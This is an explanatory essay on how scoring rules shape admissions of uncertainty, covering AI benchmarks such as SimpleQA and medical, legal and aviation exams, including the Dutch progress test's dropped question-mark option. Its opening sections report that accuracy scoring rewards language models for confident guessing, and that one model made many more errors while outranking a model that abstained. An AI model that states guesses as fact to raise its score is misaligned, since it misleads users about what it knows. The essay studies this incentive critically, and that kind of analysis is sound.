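# How scoring rules in AI benchmarks shape whether models admit uncertainty, compared with professional exams

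## What a scoring rule rewards when the answer is uncertain

Developers and researchers compare AI language models mainly by giving them tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers, and a leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. Every score depends on a scoring convention, the rule that turns correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions into points. An abstention is a response such as "I don't know" from a test-taker who is not sure enough to answer. The most common convention in AI is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, which is called number-right scoring in exams. It gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a wrong answer and an abstention count the same.

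Suppose two test-takers with the same knowledge are asked the year of a minor treaty. Each thinks 1868 is the most likely answer, with a 40% chance of being right. One writes "1868" and the other writes "I don't know". Accuracy scoring gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the guesser can expect 0.4 points and the abstainer gets 0. Over 100 such questions, the guesser gets about 40 points despite about 60 wrong answers, and the abstainer gets none, so anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the guesser knew far more.

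In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on only 2.6%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini is ahead, although it made more than three times as many errors. When the researchers instructed the models to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead did not come from knowing more. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each error in the original answers would have put GPT-5-mini ahead.

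### Abstaining, refusing and deferring

A model can decline a question for reasons other than doubt. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the research, counts every refusal to answer as abstention, whether the cause lies in the question, the model's knowledge or human values such as safety. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrates these causes with pairs of prompts that differ in a single phrase. A model can name the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, but not of *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. A question about the release date of the film *Casino Royale* is ambiguous until the user adds "2006". A model may well know how to pick a front-door lock but decline a request for a tutorial because of the possible harm.

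That last response is a safety refusal. A study of scoring and honesty has to distinguish it from abstention in the narrower sense of declining because of uncertainty. A model that refuses to explain lock-picking has not admitted ignorance, so a raw count of refusals is a poor guide to how a model handles doubt. The two behaviours are less distinct inside the models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares how open-weight models represent them and describes a shared commitment to decline, which then takes a form specific to each type.

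Deferral means passing a question or decision to someone or something better placed to handle it, as when a family doctor refers a patient to a specialist. Unlike with abstention, somebody still has to decide. A model can also ask for clarification, which is often the best response to the *Casino Royale* question, but accuracy scoring gives no credit for that either.

Epistemic character means a person's or model's stable habits in handling what they do not know (guessing, hedging, abstaining, asking or deferring). Applying the term to a model assumes only that its responses follow a pattern that an observer can measure across many questions, not that it has beliefs or virtues. Likewise, a model's probability of being right can mean the share of similar questions it gets right, whether or not it has any feeling of confidence.

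### Why guessing wins under accuracy scoring

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare two hypothetical models. Model A signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, meaning it never produces a plausible falsehood. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B scores higher than Model A when only accuracy counts. The researchers then prove a general result that covers any question and any state of uncertainty, with a proof they call trivial.

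The proof concerns binary grading, in which every response earns either 1 or 0 and every abstention earns 0. The test-taker does not know which response is correct but knows that at least one of a finite number of possible answers is. Their probabilities of being correct must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has some chance of earning the point. Its expected score is above zero, while the expected score of an abstention is exactly zero, so abstaining is never optimal, however small the chance of being correct. For example, if a question asks for a stranger's birthday and 365 dates are equally likely, guessing a date has an expected score of 1/365, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

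The result holds only for a test-taker who cares only about the expected score. It doesn't apply to questions whose marking key lists "cannot be determined" as the correct answer, since the phrase then counts as an answer like any other. The finding is old. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, worked out the best strategy for several exam scoring systems and advised candidates under number-right scoring to "never skip a question". They also rejected the common view that fill-in-the-blank tests are immune to guessing, because a student who can think of one or more possible answers is in effect facing a multiple-choice question of their own making. The same applies to a language model on SimpleQA, where the questions come without options.

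### The break-even point

An examiner can change the incentive by charging for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. A test-taker whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is greater than zero, which is to say when p(1 + L) > L, or

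p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. An examiner who wants a particular threshold can set the penalty to L = t/(1 − t). The table gives the threshold for four penalties, along with the expected score of an answer with a 40% or an 80% chance of being right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 0.4 | Expected score at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
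| 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The guess about the treaty, which has a 40% chance of being right, gains points on average if wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses points if the penalty is 3 or 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right still gains points on average at a penalty of 3, but loses one point on average at a penalty of 9.

Rewarding abstention creates the same incentive as penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, then answering earns p on average, so the test-taker should again answer only when p exceeds t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts this to a penalty rule, under which a correct answer still earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −t/(1 − t), which is −L. The conversion shifts and stretches all scores alike, so it never changes which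 of two strategies scores higher. A rule that gives 75% credit for "I don't know" therefore creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points per error. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because people find it easier to follow.

How large the penalty L should be depends on how much harm an error does. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing the expansion of an acronym with inventing a weight limit for a lift. A penalty of 1 gives the net score, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, and sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. That threshold seems too strict for a pub quiz and far too lax for the lift. One remedy is to state the penalty in the question, a design known as an open rubric.

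The threshold rule is much older than language models. Engineers who built machines to sort inputs into classes needed to know when a machine should decline to classify, or "reject", an input. Chow described the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, in which the machine should reject an input whenever the expected cost of classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 1, a rejection costs c, and the probability of classifying correctly is p, then classifying costs 1 − p on average, so the machine should classify only when p is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of c = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. An exam has the same threshold if it gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts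 4 for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank. The decision depends only on whether p is above the threshold, so the machine should classify whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for not answering. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the penalty depends on how well the next decision-maker will handle the case. Their example is a model that screens for melanoma and is weak on a non-pigmented form of the disease. Under a fixed penalty, the model would pass all such cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting this form, the patient may be better off with the model's own uncertain prediction. Where the doctor is strong, the model should refer more cases than its own uncertainty would suggest. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the next decision-maker's expected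 loss is the same on every case. A test that gives every "I don't know" the same score assumes this special case, so its scores cannot distinguish a sensible referral from a useless one.

### The exam correction for guessing

Exams have a traditional error penalty of their own. Formula scoring, also called negative marking, subtracts points for wrong answers and gives zero for a blank. Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, a study of Portuguese medical students, give the usual formula:

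S = C − W/D

Here S is the score, C the number of correct answers, W the number of wrong answers and D the number of wrong options in each question. A question with five options has D = 4, so each wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A candidate who guesses at random has a one in five chance of gaining a point and a four in five chance of losing a quarter, so the expected gain is 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. It is zero for any number of options. With L equal to 1/D, the threshold is 1/(D + 1), which is exactly the chance that a random guess is correct.

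Any partial knowledge lifts a candidate above that threshold. Someone who can rule out one of the five options has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly, so an answer is worth 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06 points, on average. Ruling out two options raises this to about 0.17. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, describes instructions for candidates to omit a question only when their answer would be a sheer guess among all the choices. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) uses decision theory to reach the same conclusion, that answering is never worse than leaving a blank for a candidate who wants the highest expected score.

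According to Leite-Mendes and colleagues, formula scoring is meant to remove the noise that lucky guesses add to marks and to encourage students to recognise what they do not know. It serves the second purpose badly. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1/D, where D is the number of wrong options, so a student who maximises their expected mark leaves a question blank only when every option seems equally likely, and even then scores no better on average than by guessing. Discouraging such a student from giving a shaky answer requires a larger penalty. If each error loses a full point, a student who has narrowed five options to three equally likely ones would score better on average by leaving the question blank.

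Even as a correction for luck, the formula rests on strong assumptions. Massengill and Shuford show that it recovers what a candidate knows only if every guess is completely blind, the candidate holds no mistaken beliefs, and guesses succeed exactly as often as chance predicts. They expected these conditions to be met very rarely. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, agreed that candidates seldom either know an answer or guess at random, but found formula scoring clearly superior under a different assumption and wanted researchers to test that assumption. *To Guess or Not to Guess* favours number-right scoring, partly because people differ in their motives and judge their own uncertainty imperfectly. The disagreement is largely about how real candidates behave, which can't be determined by algebra.

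### Scoring a stated probability

A threshold shows only whether a test-taker's confidence falls above or below it. An examiner who wants to know more can ask for a probability and mark it with a proper scoring rule, which gives test-takers the best expected score when they report their true probability. The best-known example comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) complained that forecasters were "playing the system" by choosing forecasts for their effect on the verification score instead of saying what they expected, and he wanted a score that would give them no reason to do this.

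For a yes-or-no event, the modern Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all forecasts. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the squares for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice as large. In Brier's example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would score 0.7² = 0.49 on each of the three wet occasions and 0.3² = 0.09 on each of the seven dry ones, an average of 0.21. A forecaster who ruled out rain every time would score 1 on each wet occasion and 0 on each dry one, an average of 0.30. The second forecaster would be right seven times out of ten but would get the worse score because of the false certainty on the three wet occasions. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p)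 + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right, is only part of what the score measures. The forecaster who always says "30%" is perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The actual forecasts in Brier's example, which did vary with the weather, score about 0.095 on the modern scale. Good calibration also does not imply a willingness to abstain. Kalai and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that a model that always answered wrongly, with 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error, yet users who ignored the warnings would still get only false answers.

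## Medical school tests that penalised wrong answers

For years, Dutch medical students sat a shared exam that used formula scoring: wrong answers lost points, while choosing a question mark, meaning "I don't know", scored zero. Their teachers hoped the question mark would help future doctors recognise the limits of their knowledge. In 2022 the schools moved to a new exam without that option. Thousands of students sat both versions, so researchers could compare how the same people did under each.

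### The Dutch progress test

Maastricht's medical school introduced the progress test in the 1970s, along with problem-based learning, a method in which students direct much of their own study. According to Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2024), in *Computer Adaptive vs. Non-adaptive Medical Progress Testing*, the school wanted to stop students from studying only for the exam at the end of each unit. The progress test covered the whole of medicine at the level of a new doctor, so there was little point in revising for it. Other schools joined from the 1990s, and by 2016 more than 10,000 students at five schools were taking it (Tio, Schutte and colleagues, 2016, *The progress test of medicine*).

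At each sitting, students from first year to final year had four hours to answer the same 200 multiple-choice questions. A student could take the test four times a year for six years, or 24 times in all. The pass mark rose from one sitting to the next and depended on how the whole group had scored. At the end of each year, the schools combined the four results into a single grade of fail, pass or good. The scoring convention therefore had consequences for students, although no single sitting decided the year's grade.

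A correct answer earned one point and a question mark earned nothing. Wrong answers carried the usual correction for guessing, according to Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*. Questions had two to five options, so the penalty ranged from a full point with two options to a quarter of a point with five, and the confidence above which answering was worthwhile ranged from 50% to 20%. Van Wijk and colleagues give the penalty for three options as a third of a point instead of a half. That looks like a mistake, since blind guessing would then gain a ninth of a point per question on average.

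The question mark also had an educational purpose. Nobody expected first-year students to know most of the answers, so the schools could either make them guess or let them admit they didn't know. According to Tio and colleagues, the schools chose the second because they felt it "important for students to learn that they cannot know everything". Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, mention a related argument, that doctors in clinical practice should be able to judge whether they know enough to make an informed guess, rather than merely guessing.

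As usual with this correction, the penalty for a wrong answer was too small to do much to support the schools' advice to admit doubt. A student with partial knowledge who followed that advice could expect a lower mark than an equally knowledgeable student who answered.

### Experiments with the question mark

The organisers had early signs that students were holding back knowledge. Tio and colleagues describe an exercise in which students who chose the question mark because they did not know an answer also marked the option they thought most likely. The share of correct answers was lower under formula scoring than when these guesses were counted, which suggested to them that students use more of their partial knowledge when they have to choose an answer. They accepted that the question mark might disadvantage students who were reluctant to guess, but kept it for its educational value.

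Ravesloot and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on a related exam for Dutch radiology residents, who are qualified doctors training as specialists. The exam had 200 true/false statements and deducted a full point for each error. In November 2010 the researchers split the statements into two sets of 100 and randomly divided 337 residents into two groups. Each group answered one set under formula scoring with a "don't know" option, then the other under number-right scoring without it. The groups took the sets in opposite order so that an easier set would not be mistaken for an effect of the scoring rule. Under formula scoring, residents chose "don't know" for 26% of the statements in one group and 30% in the other.

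The researchers then examined why residents' formula scores differed. Length of training, gender and the set of questions together explained 33% of the variance, a standard measure of how spread out scores are. Knowledge, measured by the number-right score on the other set, explained another 27%. Use of "don't know", including a difference in its effect between men and women, explained a further 8%. At the same level of training and number-right score, each extra percentage point of "don't know" answers was associated with a formula score about 0.39 points lower for men and 0.25 points lower for women.

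Ravesloot and colleagues took the 8% as evidence that formula scoring measures caution as well as knowledge, but the figure may overstate the effect of caution. Some of the 8% could be a difference in knowledge that the number-right score missed, because a score from 100 true/false statements is a noisy measure and residents who know less also choose "don't know" more often. The residents in this experiment were also older and better trained than the students who sat the main progress test.

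Formula scoring, however, gave more reliable scores, meaning that the questions ranked residents more consistently. On a common index of reliability that normally runs from 0 to 1, the average was 0.74 with the "don't know" option and 0.62 without it. In the nine of ten comparisons that favoured formula scoring, a number-right test would have needed between 33 and 230 extra questions to be as reliable. The researchers saw a choice between a bias against cautious people and a greater role for luck in everyone's scores.

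Two years later, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues got the opposite result on reliability. They tested 298 second-, third- and fourth-year medical students from four Dutch schools, all of whom were used to both kinds of scoring. Each student answered 100 old progress-test questions under number-right scoring and 100 under formula scoring. They analysed the answers with a Rasch model, which places students' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. Reliability was 0.80 and 0.82 on the two number-right tests, against 0.73 and 0.77 under formula scoring.

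The model also identified questions that did not work as intended, for instance because students who answered wrongly had more ability on average than those who answered correctly. There were 36 such questions under formula scoring and 12 under number-right scoring. A penalty may well produce that pattern, because abler students try a difficult question and sometimes lose points, while weaker students choose the question mark and lose nothing.

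Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues left out first-year students, who would have had to guess most often, and removed questions that performed poorly before calculating reliability. The radiology exam used true/false statements, where a blind guess is right half the time, so forcing people to answer means luck affects their scores a good deal. A "don't know" option probably improves reliability most when many test-takers would otherwise guess blindly.

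If an exam is supposed to measure medical knowledge alone, differences in how often students answer "don't know" distort the score. Ravesloot and colleagues point out that some of this variation is relevant if the exam is also supposed to measure how well people judge their own knowledge. Formula scoring was difficult for the Dutch schools because it combined knowledge and self-judgement in a single number, so a careful student who knew a lot could get the same middling mark as a bold student who knew less.

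### Why the schools dropped the option

The schools changed the test largely for practical reasons. *Logistieke organisatie van de computer-adaptieve interuniversitaire voortgangstoets geneeskunde (iVTG)* (Donkers, van den Brink and colleagues, 2024) describes the work behind each paper sitting. Every school had to find supervised space for 1,500 to 2,000 students at the same time, suspend its teaching and call trainees back from their hospital placements. Couriers then took the answer sheets to Maastricht for marking. This became harder and more expensive as more schools joined.

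A joint working group with a member from every school looked for a test that students could take at different times. The students would need different questions, because those who finished first could otherwise pass on the answers. Scores on different tests are comparable only if the organisers know how hard each question is. The schools could calculate this from years of answers to old questions, and could then also let a computer choose questions to suit each student.

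They tried out this adaptive test in May 2022 and introduced it for regular use at seven schools that September. Utrecht, the last of the eight Dutch medical schools, joined in September 2023, which brought the number of students to about 13,000. The test begins with six randomly chosen questions, which give a first estimate of the student's level. The computer then selects 114 more, each close in difficulty to the latest estimate, which it revises after every answer. Another 15 questions are on trial and don't count. The test has 135 questions in total and lasts up to three hours.

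Radboudumc's *De nieuwe voortgangstoets*, a guide for students at the university medical centre in Nijmegen, gives further reasons for the change. The last paper booklet ran to 42 pages, and completing it had become a test of stamina. Giving thousands of people the same questions increased the risk of large-scale fraud. Most of the questions were far too hard for first-year students, so their results depended on the few they could answer, and some students failed when they should have passed.

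The guide explains briefly that the question mark option was dropped because it did not suit the new format. The computer needs an answer to each question before it can choose the next, and students will also meet fewer questions that are completely beyond them. Neither the guide nor the organisers' account gives unfairness to cautious students as a reason for the change.

An adaptive test could perhaps have kept some form of the question mark option. In their Rasch analysis, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues treated the question mark as a response ranked between a wrong answer and a correct one, so in principle a computer could use it to estimate a student's level. But many questions performed poorly in that analysis, so this might not have worked well.

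The move gave the schools a shorter test that was easier to run. In the May 2022 trial, 1,432 students at three schools took both versions within a week of each other. Van Wijk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets of scores, out of a maximum of 1. Among first-years it was only 0.51, perhaps because they had left so many questions unanswered on the paper version.

Students could no longer record that they did not know an answer. Of the 422 who commented on the trial, 87 said they missed the question mark option, and 112 missed being able to return to earlier questions. Almost 80% of those who filled in the questionnaire found the new test harder. The computer keeps choosing questions at the edge of what a student knows, so everyone gets about half of them wrong, and students have to answer every question. The schools no longer learn which questions their students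 would rather have left unanswered.

The change took effect nationwide because the schools already wrote the questions together, set the same test and applied the same pass marks. Once the working group had settled on a new format, the scoring rule changed for almost every medical student in the country within months.

### What students' blanks had concealed

The switch also allowed a much larger check of whether the question mark option had made scores understate what students knew. Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, linked the results of 5,914 students at seven schools who had taken at least two of the old tests in 2021–22 and three of the new ones between May 2022 and May 2023. They excluded old tests taken at home without supervision during the pandemic, then compared students who had the same score on the old test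 but had left different numbers of questions blank.

Suppose two students take a 200-question test that has four options per question and deducts a third of a point for each wrong answer. One answers everything, gets 110 right and 90 wrong, and scores 110 − 30 = 80. The other gets 90 right and 30 wrong, leaves 80 blank, and scores 90 − 10 = 80. If the second student knew nothing about those 80 questions, guessing at random would add about 20 correct answers, for a total of about 110, the same as the first student. The two should then do equally well on a test that makes everyone answer every question. If the second student does better, they must have known something about the questions they left blank.

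The table shows the effect of using the question mark to leave more answers blank. It gives this effect in standard deviations, a measure of how far students typically are from their group's average. In the first year, a student whose use of the question mark was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test than a student with the same old score and average use of the question mark.

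| Year of study | Students | Effect of more blanks on the new score | Correlation between old and new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,067 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 415 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2,615 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

The effect was positive in every year but fell by more than half between the first and the fifth. The formula had therefore undervalued students who left many blanks, most of all the newest students, for whom the schools most wanted the option of leaving blanks.

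The results were less consistent when Van Wijk and colleagues sorted each year's students into clusters with similar patterns of scores. In the fourth year, a cluster of 518 students neither gained nor lost from the removal of the question mark, which suggests that they had used it about as well as they could. In the fifth year, the effect of removing it was negative within most clusters, though positive for the year as a whole. One cluster of 236 fifth-years had left very few blanks and scored above average on the old test, but scored slightly below average on the new one. The researchers suggest that these students had learned to use the old rules to their advantage, but call such explanations speculative.

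The overall results deserve more weight than the clusters. The researchers formed the clusters from the same scores they then compared within each cluster, which can change or even reverse a trend. The overall comparison has limits too, because the new test also stopped students from returning to earlier questions, and most students took it months later. But the effect is large among first-years and consistent with the earlier experiments.

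### Who loses under a penalty

The objection to penalties is that they make marks depend partly on temperament. Formula scoring sets one confidence threshold for everybody, but a risk-averse person will often prefer a certain zero to a gamble that is slightly in their favour. If two students are each 30% sure of the answer to 40 five-option questions, each answer is worth an eighth of a point on average. A student who answers them all can therefore expect to finish five points ahead of one who leaves them all blank, despite knowing no more.

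If caution varies between groups of people, so will the loss, and most of the research has compared men and women. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (Baldiga, 2013) describes a laboratory experiment that used practice questions from American history tests. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty for wrong answers. When there was a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although they knew as much and were as confident. Differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap, so "risk aversion" is a somewhat loose term for the cause.

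Rewarding blanks instead of penalising errors doesn't remove the gender gap in answering. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, studied about 10,000 maths tests in which half of the questions gave a point for a blank answer and the other half gave nothing. Women left more of the rewarded questions blank than men did, and this hurt their final scores. Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, found that women also answered fewer questions than men in a high-stakes professional exam taken by highly trained candidates.

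When Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its university entrance exam, a large gap between men and women in the number of questions skipped became smaller. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

However, a penalty is only one possible cause of such gaps. *Gender gaps in Mathematics and Language* reports that, among Chileans who applied to university between 2015 and 2020, women did better than men on a school language test but worse on the language part of the entrance exam. Attitudes to risk, self-confidence, competition or time pressure might explain this, but the study's design cannot separate them.

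Other studies have found no disadvantage for women. *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* reports a field experiment with more than 500 students at a Spanish university, which randomly varied which questions in a microeconomics exam carried a penalty. Women did better than men with and without the penalty. Among the Dutch radiology residents, women chose "don't know" about three percentage points more often than men of similar knowledge, but they used it more skilfully and had no net loss. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* found no significant gender gap in its own negatively marked tests. However, it cites eight years of true/false exams at another medical school in which men had a clear advantage.

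The Portuguese study looked at attitudes more directly. Leite-Mendes and colleagues gave medical students questionnaires about their willingness to take risks and their tolerance of ambiguity, meaning incomplete or unreliable information. They compared the replies with the students' earlier results on immunology and microbiology tests, each of which included 100 true/false questions with a penalty for wrong answers. On average, students had left more than a third of these questions blank. Neither gender nor attitude to everyday risk was related to the number of blanks.

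Students with higher course grades left fewer blanks in both exams. Of the attitudes measured, only aversion to ambiguity in medicine was linked to blanks. The scale asked students how they would view a cancer screening test of uncertain value. In immunology, but not microbiology, students with very high or very low aversion to ambiguity left more questions blank and got fewer right than those in the middle. A pattern found in one of two exams at one school is weak evidence about ambiguity, and the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of risk or gender. Leite-Mendes and colleagues nevertheless advise against formula scoring. They argue that it discourages students from using partial knowledge, although doctors often have to make decisions with incomplete information.

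### How large the distortion is

A penalty for wrong answers can be unfair in principle but have little practical effect. In *Hit or Miss?*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016) measured the trade-off in the Turkish university entrance exam, where only about a third of candidates won a place. Each test in the exam had 45 five-option questions, and candidates lost a quarter of a point for each wrong answer.

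The researchers knew candidates' total scores but not their answers to individual questions, so they had to infer who was skipping. Someone who answers all 45 questions and gets C of them right scores C − (45 − C)/4, which equals 1.25C − 11.25. The possible scores for candidates who never skip are therefore 1.25 points apart, and a cluster of candidates at those scores indicates how many answered everything. The researchers used patterns like this to estimate how sure different groups needed to be before they would answer.

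A candidate who cared only about the expected score would answer whenever the best option had more than a 20% chance of being right. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers put the actual cut-off for high-ability candidates at about 26% for men and 27% for women. Both groups were more cautious than they needed to be to maximise their expected score. The small difference between them matters only when a candidate's confidence falls between the two figures, where answering gains just 0.08 points on average.

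Candidates with low expected scores took more risks. Akyol and colleagues link this to the minimum score needed to be considered for a place, since someone who expects to fall short has little to lose by guessing. So how people respond to a penalty depends on what the marks are used for as well as on their character.

When Akyol and colleagues simulated the exam without a penalty, women's share of the top 5% of candidates rose from 39.9% to 40.2%. Men made up 55.9% of all candidates but about 60% of the top 5% with or without the penalty, so most of their over-representation had other causes. Penalties made the exam better at identifying the most able candidates. Raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point improved selection about as much as adding 25 questions to a 45-question test. On balance, the researchers favour keeping a penalty.

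That conclusion may not hold for every exam. In another simulation, men of median ability answered 1.83% more questions correctly than women of the same ability under the Turkish rule, and 5.13% more under the harsher rule of the Finnish entrance exam. Those figures exaggerate women's disadvantage, since people who skip questions also avoid some penalties, but they suggest that a heavier penalty makes differences in caution matter more. The Turkish candidates had also prepared intensively for an exam they understood well. The distortion was much easier to see among first-year medical students in the Netherlands, who had less practice with the rules and faced far more questions they could not answer.

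### Whether the habit lasted

None of these studies tests whether the question mark made doctors more willing to admit doubt, a benefit for which the Dutch schools might have accepted some distortion in their marks. The studies compare answers to one set of exam questions with answers to another, or with replies to a questionnaire. None follows students into clinical work to see whether they ask for help, refer patients or say "I don't know" more readily than doctors who trained without the option.

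Results from the test give little sign that students developed a habit of admitting uncertainty. Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis in which students in later years were more likely than first-years to guess and get the answer wrong, and they ask what educational purpose the "don't know" option served. Van Wijk and colleagues cite the same analysis as evidence that students became worse at judging their own knowledge as they advanced.

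Senior students may give more wrong answers because they understand the scoring rule, not because they have forgotten their limits. They face higher pass marks and have partial knowledge of many more questions. Under formula scoring they are right to attempt those questions, even if they get more wrong as a result.

Researchers would need a comparison group to separate the effect of the question mark option from that of growing older and learning medicine. The Dutch system may have created one by accident, because Utrecht joined the national test only after the option had been removed. A study could compare how graduates of Utrecht and the other schools handle uncertainty on the wards, although the schools also differ in other ways.

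## Licensing and certification exams, and whether practitioners admit uncertainty

Licensing and certification exams decide whether someone may practise at all, so their scoring rules could affect how professionals handle doubt even more than those of the Dutch progress test, which followed students through medical school. Examiners in American medicine and law, and in European aviation, use number-right scoring, under which a candidate who is unsure should always guess. Candidates in the European anaesthetists' exam used to lose points for errors, until the examiners decided that candidates were learning the wrong lesson from the penalty.

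### Exams that reward a guess

American doctors qualify through the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of tests called Steps. USMLE's advice page for candidates, *Multiple-Choice Questions*, recommends guessing when unsure, because the exam counts unanswered questions as wrong. In its bulletin for 2027 candidates, USMLE (2026) says passing usually requires answering about 60% of questions correctly, though the figure varies between Steps and between versions of the same Step.

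Suppose a candidate knows the answers to half the questions on an exam with five options per question. Guessing blindly at the rest would add 10 percentage points on average, for an expected score of 60%. A candidate with the same knowledge who left those questions blank would score 50% and fail. Examiners can allow for lucky guesses when they set the pass mark, so the rule need not let weak doctors through. But a candidate who declines to guess then needs more knowledge to pass.

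The American Board of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ABMGG), which certifies specialists, states the same policy. Its *Scoring the Examination* tells candidates that nobody is expected to know every answer, but that they should answer every question, even one that is completely unfamiliar. The Dutch medical schools started from a similar idea but used it to justify letting students say when they don't know an answer.

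In law, the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the exam material that most US jurisdictions use to admit lawyers. Its Multistate Bar Examination has 200 multiple-choice questions, of which 175 count toward the score. According to NCBE's *Preparing for the MBE*, the score depends on the number of correct answers, and wrong answers lose no points here either. The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Bar Examination (MBE)* describes the exam's purpose as assessing how well candidates can apply legal principles and reasoning to a given set of facts. That description does not mention knowing when to look something up.

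A new bar exam, which NCBE scheduled for ten jurisdictions from July 2026, keeps the rule and adds partial credit. NCBE's *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025) lists one point for choosing the right option out of four and up to two points for choosing the right two out of six. The score on a question can't fall below zero, so a blind guess earns, on average, a quarter of a point on the first kind of question and two-thirds of a point on the second.

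Half of the marks come from written work and longer tasks, some of which supply statutes and court decisions for candidates to use. The exam covers investigation and legal research, so an answer might earn credit for identifying what a lawyer still needs to find out, depending on the task's marking guide. Candidates gain nothing on the multiple-choice questions by admitting they don't know the answer.

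The European rule on theory exams for pilots does not penalize wrong answers, even though errors in aviation can kill. The version in *FCL.025 Theoretical knowledge examinations for the issue of licences and ratings* (2016) sets a pass mark of 75% and states, "There is no penalty marking." The same sentence appears in the regulations of the GCAA, the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates, whose papers include air law, meteorology and human performance. Neither text gives a reason. On a paper with four options per question, a candidate who knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest would score 75% on average.

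### Why European anaesthetists dropped the penalty

Candidates for the first part of the European Diploma in Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care used to mark each statement "true", "false" or "don't know". They lost a full point for each error, so answering "true" or "false" raised a candidate's expected score only if the candidate was more than 50% sure. Goldik (2008), in *Abandoning negative marking*, announced on behalf of the board of examiners that the exam would drop both the penalty and the "don't know" box from October 2008, and explained the board's reasons at length.

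The examiners had noticed that candidates were leaving about a quarter of the questions unanswered. Some of the skipped questions had been especially good at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Examiners often reuse such questions to compare one year's candidates with the next, so missing answers could make future pass marks less reliable.

Goldik also argued that candidates left questions blank despite having relevant knowledge. Hammond and colleagues asked people on an exam revision course to attempt every question and say how sure they were. They were right 89.2% of the time when they were sure, 75% when they made an educated guess, and 65% when they thought they were guessing wildly. Even with a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, these wild guesses would gain an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 points each.

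ESAIC's later *Instructions to Candidates* (2024) describes a diploma paper of 60 questions with five statements each, or 300 decisions. On a paper of that size, a candidate who left a quarter of them blank under the old rule would have skipped 75. Answering those would have added about 22 points if the candidate's guesses were as good as those on the revision course. The true gain may be lower, since people who sign up for a revision course probably know more than most about the answers they call wild guesses.

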